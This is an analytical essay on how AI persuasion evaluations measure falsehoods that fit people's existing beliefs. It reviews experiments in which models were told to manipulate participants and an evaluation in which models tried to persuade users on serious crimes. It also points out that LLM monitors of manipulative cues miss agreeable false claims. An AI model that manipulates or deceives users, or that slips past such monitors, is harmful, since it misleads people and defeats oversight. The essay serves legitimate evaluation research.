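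Measures that target particular falsehoods avoid much of this drawback. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, marking false headlines as "False" had more than three times the effect of an AI label, and the researchers put that mark only on headlines that were false. Somebody would have to check the Mill Road post against the council's readings before marking it this way.

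## Do evaluations of AI persuasion measure this, and how could they?

Current evaluations of AI persuasion don't measure whether falsehoods escape scrutiny when they fit what people already believe. They mostly score how far an AI moves people's opinions, or how often it tries to. Google DeepMind has come closest, by reporting separately on people who already leaned towards the AI's position. But it didn't compare true claims with false ones, record whether anyone checked the claims, or contact participants again later. An experiment that did all three could reverse which falsehoods rank as more dangerous.

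### Strengthening and flipping opinions

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated proposals such as letting British police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had more drawbacks.

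The researchers then randomly split the participants into three groups. One group exchanged at least five messages with a model that had the hidden goal of winning them over to one side and was told to use manipulative techniques. The second group talked to a model with the same kind of goal, but it was not told to manipulate them and was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The third group read one-sided arguments on cards. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented.

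Akbulut and colleagues counted changes of opinion in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who already leaned the AI's way, or started at exactly 50, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed 50. Strengthening therefore roughly measures the effect of arguments that agree with a person's initial view, and flipping measures the effect of arguments that oppose it.

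The table shows the share of people who changed in each way. The odds ratios in brackets compare each AI with the cards.

| Change | Subject | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Strengthened | Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Strengthened | Health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
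| Flipped | Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Flipped | Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The largest odds ratio, 4.76, comes from finance. Among people who already leaned towards the fund that the manipulative AI promoted, 316 became much firmer and 328 did not, which gives odds of 0.96. With the cards, 99 became much firmer and 489 did not, which gives odds of 0.20. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 4.76. The share of people who became much firmer was 49% with the AI and 17% with the cards, so it was about three times as high, not nearly five.

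In health, people who already leaned towards a supplement were *less* likely to become firmer in that view after talking to the AI that had only a goal than after reading the cards (odds ratio 0.73, 95% interval 0.58 to 0.93). Participants rated the model 4.25 out of 5 for repeating itself on health, compared with 3.22 on policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that its health safeguards made it stick closely to the information it had been given. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users. So an AI that sides with someone doesn't always strengthen their view more than a few well-chosen cards would.

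In policy the ratios were higher for flipping, and in finance they were higher for strengthening. These ratios can't show whether the AI's arguments worked better on people who already agreed, because the two kinds of change require different amounts of movement. Someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80 to count as strengthened, while someone who starts at 90 only has to reach 95. Someone at 45 needs to gain just over 5 points to flip, and someone at 10 needs more than 40. Average movement in points, reported separately for people at each starting level, would be more informative.

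People's opinions and actions didn't always change together either. Both AIs led more people than the cards did to sign a policy petition (40% and 39%, compared with 34%) and to invest a bonus in their chosen funds (62% and 60%, compared with 52%). In health, neither AI significantly changed what people did. Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to become firmer in their views on policy and health, but more likely to act.

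### Counting manipulative cues

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. The cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They used another language model to check every reply for these cues.

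At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. Yet on policy topics, the two models changed people's opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on institutions or the media were associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and a model may appeal to fear because a person is already resisting. Still, a developer who cut the number of cues by two-thirds could easily find that the model was still just as persuasive.

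A calm, agreeable falsehood may contain none of the eight cues. Suppose a chatbot tells the driver, "The council's readings have gone up since the lanes opened, which fits what you've noticed about the queues." This is false, but it doesn't frighten her, blame anyone or hurry her. False statements of fact aren't among the cues, so a monitor built only on this list wouldn't flag it.

The model that marked the cues was also less reliable on borderline cases. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human raters' judgments only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who looked at a small sample agreed with the model slightly more than with those raters. Their agreement with the model was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

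### Counting attempts to persuade

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation measures how willing models are to try to persuade, not whether anyone changes their mind. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) justify this choice in *It's the Thought that Counts*, arguing that a failed attempt still matters because the same message might work on someone else, and that researchers can't ethically test the worst topics on real people.

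The evaluation has 600 topics in six groups, from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, weakening human control of AI, and serious crimes. For each topic, the researchers tell a model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, over three rounds of conversation. Another model then labels whether each message attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

All the models tested argued for the harmless claims every time. They differed most on serious crimes. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 criminal topics, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade on about 30% of the topics, while o3, o4-mini and a few others nearly always refused.

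The labelling model's yes-or-no answers matched the majority view of three human raters in 84% of a balanced sample. But when Kowal and colleagues asked it to grade the strength of an attempt on a 100-step scale, it did hardly better than chance.

Costello and colleagues used this labelling model to check that their chatbots had followed instructions in the conspiracy experiments. The ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. An attempt score works well for this check, since researchers can't measure how persuasive a falsehood is if the chatbot never argues for it.

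The evaluation doesn't test congenial persuasion, though. The simulated user always starts with a belief between 0 and 20 out of 100, so every claim goes against what the user already believes. The software can already start the user anywhere from 0 to 100, so a congenial version would be easy to run.

Scoring it would be harder. Kowal and colleagues count *reinforcing* a belief as a persuasion attempt, but a chatbot can do that just by agreeing. If the driver says the lanes have dirtied the air and the chatbot replies that she's right, it's unclear whether that reply is an attempt to persuade her. In a longer, ten-round test, the share of messages labelled as attempts fell as conversations drifted into side topics or flattery. But flattery might be what an evaluator should look for when a user already half believes a falsehood.

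### What developers and the EU require

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond. These frameworks have sometimes included persuasion and sometimes left it out. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main framework, the Preparedness Framework. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, who thought that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

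Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its own framework. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still called this threshold "exploratory".

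Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists manipulation as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company assesses how close the model is to each threshold. The new version also added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant but less severe risks in weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not in manipulation. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels but complained that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

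In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back into its published commitments with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation among its main risks. The document sets out how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (EU), while the Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's basis for managing the most serious risks.

The EU requirements come from a code of practice, finalised in July 2025, that companies can sign to show that they are following the AI Act. The code includes a warning, reproduced in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), that following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the law. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

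The relevant chapter, which anyone can read online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes this risk as strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. It mentions long conversations in particular, and influence that people "cannot reasonably detect". Companies that sign the code commit to:

- testing the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, which can include simulations and experiments with people
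- setting measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached
- bringing in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable
- reporting to the EU's AI Office before they put the model on the market, and monitoring it afterwards

The code doesn't specify which outcome to measure, so a company could probably satisfy it with an experiment that reports only the average change in attitudes. If the concern is influence that people can't detect, an evaluation should also test whether they detected it. The company frameworks have a related gap. Google's threshold concerns models that *change* beliefs, and a chatbot that barely changes people's beliefs but makes them harder to correct might never come near it.

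### What an average change leaves out

Averaging the change in people's beliefs can make an AI that agrees with them seem less persuasive than it is, because people who are already fairly sure can't become much surer. Costello and colleagues avoided this problem only by studying undecided people.

Averages also don't distinguish deception from other persuasion. Most of the policy questions that Akbulut and colleagues used have no true or false answer, so moving towards the AI's position was neither a mistake nor an improvement. Measuring deception requires some claims known to be true and others known to be false.

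Participants in the policy experiments couldn't check anything they were told. Akbulut and colleagues stopped them from leaving the browser window so that nobody would discover that the charities were fake. This was a sensible way to protect the experiment, but it removed the most direct form of scrutiny. The researchers also measured opinions only once after the conversation, and nobody tried to correct them before that. The results therefore don't distinguish opinions that would have faded within days from those that would have lasted.

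Akbulut and colleagues did measure something close to suspicion. On policy topics, participants rated the two chatbots 3.7 and 3.5 out of 5 for being "balanced and objective", although both had instructions to argue for one side. The published averages combine people whose views the AI shared with people whose views it opposed. They plan to release their data, so other researchers could soon compare the two groups easily. If people rated the AI as more balanced when it took their side, that would support Rathje and colleagues' finding about chatbots that agree with their users, in a much larger sample that includes people outside the United States.

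Simulated users solve none of these problems. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with a language model, the share of replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% for the model told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% for the model given only a goal. The simulated users varied in how much they knew and how strongly they resisted, but they did not wait in queues or have friends to forward posts to. Researchers also can't learn how often people check claims by having a model play the user.

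### A more informative experiment

A better experiment would vary whether a claim is congenial or contrarian, whether it's true or false, and whether people get it from an AI or from a fixed text. That makes eight combinations. It could use short factual findings from obscure research, some of them reversed, as Stein and colleagues did. Anyone who looked up the original paper could find out what it really said. The experiment would run as follows:

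1. A week beforehand, participants rate how likely they think each of about 20 claims is to be true. They also say how much they would *like* each one to be true, which helps separate wishes from expectations.
2. For each participant, software picks at random either a claim that she rated between 60 and 80 or one that she rated between 20 and 40. Starting points equally far from 50 are useful because the same weak evidence should move both by about the same number of points.
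3. She discusses the claim with an AI that argues for it, or reads a text that does. The original paper is one click away throughout, and software records whether she opens it.
4. She rates the claim again, and then says how honest and balanced the source seemed. The order matters, because asking about honesty first might make her suspicious.
5. A week later she rates the claim once more, reads a correction if the claim was false, and gives a new rating. She gives a last one a week after that.

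In the second step, the software randomly gives each person either a claim she leans towards or one she leans against, so researchers can study both without comparing different kinds of people. It also helps to use claims that some participants lean towards and others lean against, so that one group of claims isn't easier to argue for.

For each combination, the experiment would measure the immediate change in belief, discernment, how often people checked, how much they suspected the source, and how much of a falsehood they still believed after the delayed correction. Signal detection measures can separate discernment from acceptance bias.

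Several comparison groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would talk to the AI about something unrelated, to show how far ratings drift on their own. Another would read the correction without having seen the falsehood. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant who returns to her starting level has fully recovered from the falsehood, because the correction alone might have taken her well below that level. To keep the AI and the fixed text comparable, researchers could write each text from the claims the AI made to another participant. Otherwise, any difference might arise only because the AI supplied more facts.

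The analysis should compare whole groups rather than compare people who checked the paper with people who didn't, because those who checked probably had doubts already. Requiring a small extra group to open the paper would show how much checking changes people's minds when it isn't their own idea.

Researchers could also give the finished conversations to the automated judges built by Kowal and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues. If the judges flagged the congenial falsehoods less often than the contrarian ones, they would share the readers' weakness.

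The experiment would need to be large, mainly because of the last outcome. About 50 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 12% and 35% of people checking. For the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference in how much of the rise survives a correction, the researchers would need four groups of nearly 800, or about 3,100 people, if individual changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points. The comparison takes four groups because each surviving rise is itself a difference between people who met the falsehood and people who saw only the correction. If a fifth of them don't return, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,900. A company that has already run experiments with 10,000 people could easily recruit that many.

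### Misleading people responsibly

A delayed correction leaves people misled for a week, whereas the experiments by Costello and colleagues corrected everyone before they left. This is harder to justify, so the study should use claims that nobody is likely to act on. Claims about vaccines or voting dates would be poor choices. The researchers should also send the correction to everyone who drops out. The consent form should warn people that some of the information may be false and that they will find out later which parts were. This warning would probably make everyone a little more suspicious, so the experiment might underestimate how readily people accept a falsehood in ordinary life.

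Researchers also need to check that the debriefing works. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. A quiz shows that participants have understood the correction, but they may still reason from the falsehood, as readers of the warehouse fire story did. The debriefing conversations used by Costello and colleagues are a better model, because belief was measured again afterwards. Anyone whose belief was still higher than before the study could get a second, more detailed correction.

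### How the measure changes the ranking

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI makes a false claim that fits what people already believe. Average belief in the claim rises from 70 to 78, 12% of people check it, and 5 points of the rise remain after a correction. When the AI makes a false claim that goes against what people believe, average belief rises from 30 to 42, but 35% of people check it and 1 point remains after the correction.

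| Measure | Congenial falsehood | Contrarian falsehood | Which looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise straight afterwards | 8 points | 12 points | Contrarian |
| People who check | 12% | 35% | Congenial |
| Share of the rise that the correction removes | 38% | 92% | Congenial |
| Rise left after the correction | 5 points | 1 point | Congenial |

An evaluation that stopped after the conversation would rate the contrarian falsehood as 1.5 times as dangerous as the congenial one. Part of that difference comes from where people started. Moving from 30 to 42 multiplies the odds by about 1.7. An equally strong congenial argument would move someone from 70 to about 80, a rise of 10 points rather than 12.

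Google's categories would miss both changes in a typical participant. A move from 70 to 78 covers less than half the distance to 100, and a move from 30 to 42 doesn't cross 50. Real participants would vary, and some would pass each threshold, but the number would depend heavily on where they started.

How many people see a correction also affects which falsehood does more harm. The contrarian one leaves the larger rise if nobody sees a correction (12 points against 8), but the congenial one does if everyone sees it (5 points against 1). If half of each audience sees it, the average rise is 6.5 points for both.

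That calculation ignores the people who check for themselves. If a check has the same effect as the correction, checking alone lowers the average rise to about 7.6 points for the congenial falsehood and 8.2 for the contrarian one, so the contrarian one is still slightly worse before any correction goes out. The congenial falsehood becomes the more harmful of the two once the correction reaches about 11% of the people who haven't checked. The difference in checking, which no current evaluation records, therefore lowers the break-even point from 50% to 11%.

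These figures assume that corrections work much less well on congenial falsehoods, but most direct tests have found that they work about equally well on both kinds. If the correction instead removed three-quarters of each rise, 2 points would remain for the congenial falsehood and 3 for the contrarian one. The contrarian falsehood would then leave the larger rise however many people saw the correction, even though far more people had checked it. Ratings taken straight after the conversation would be identical in these two situations, so an evaluation would have to measure both checking and correction to tell them apart.
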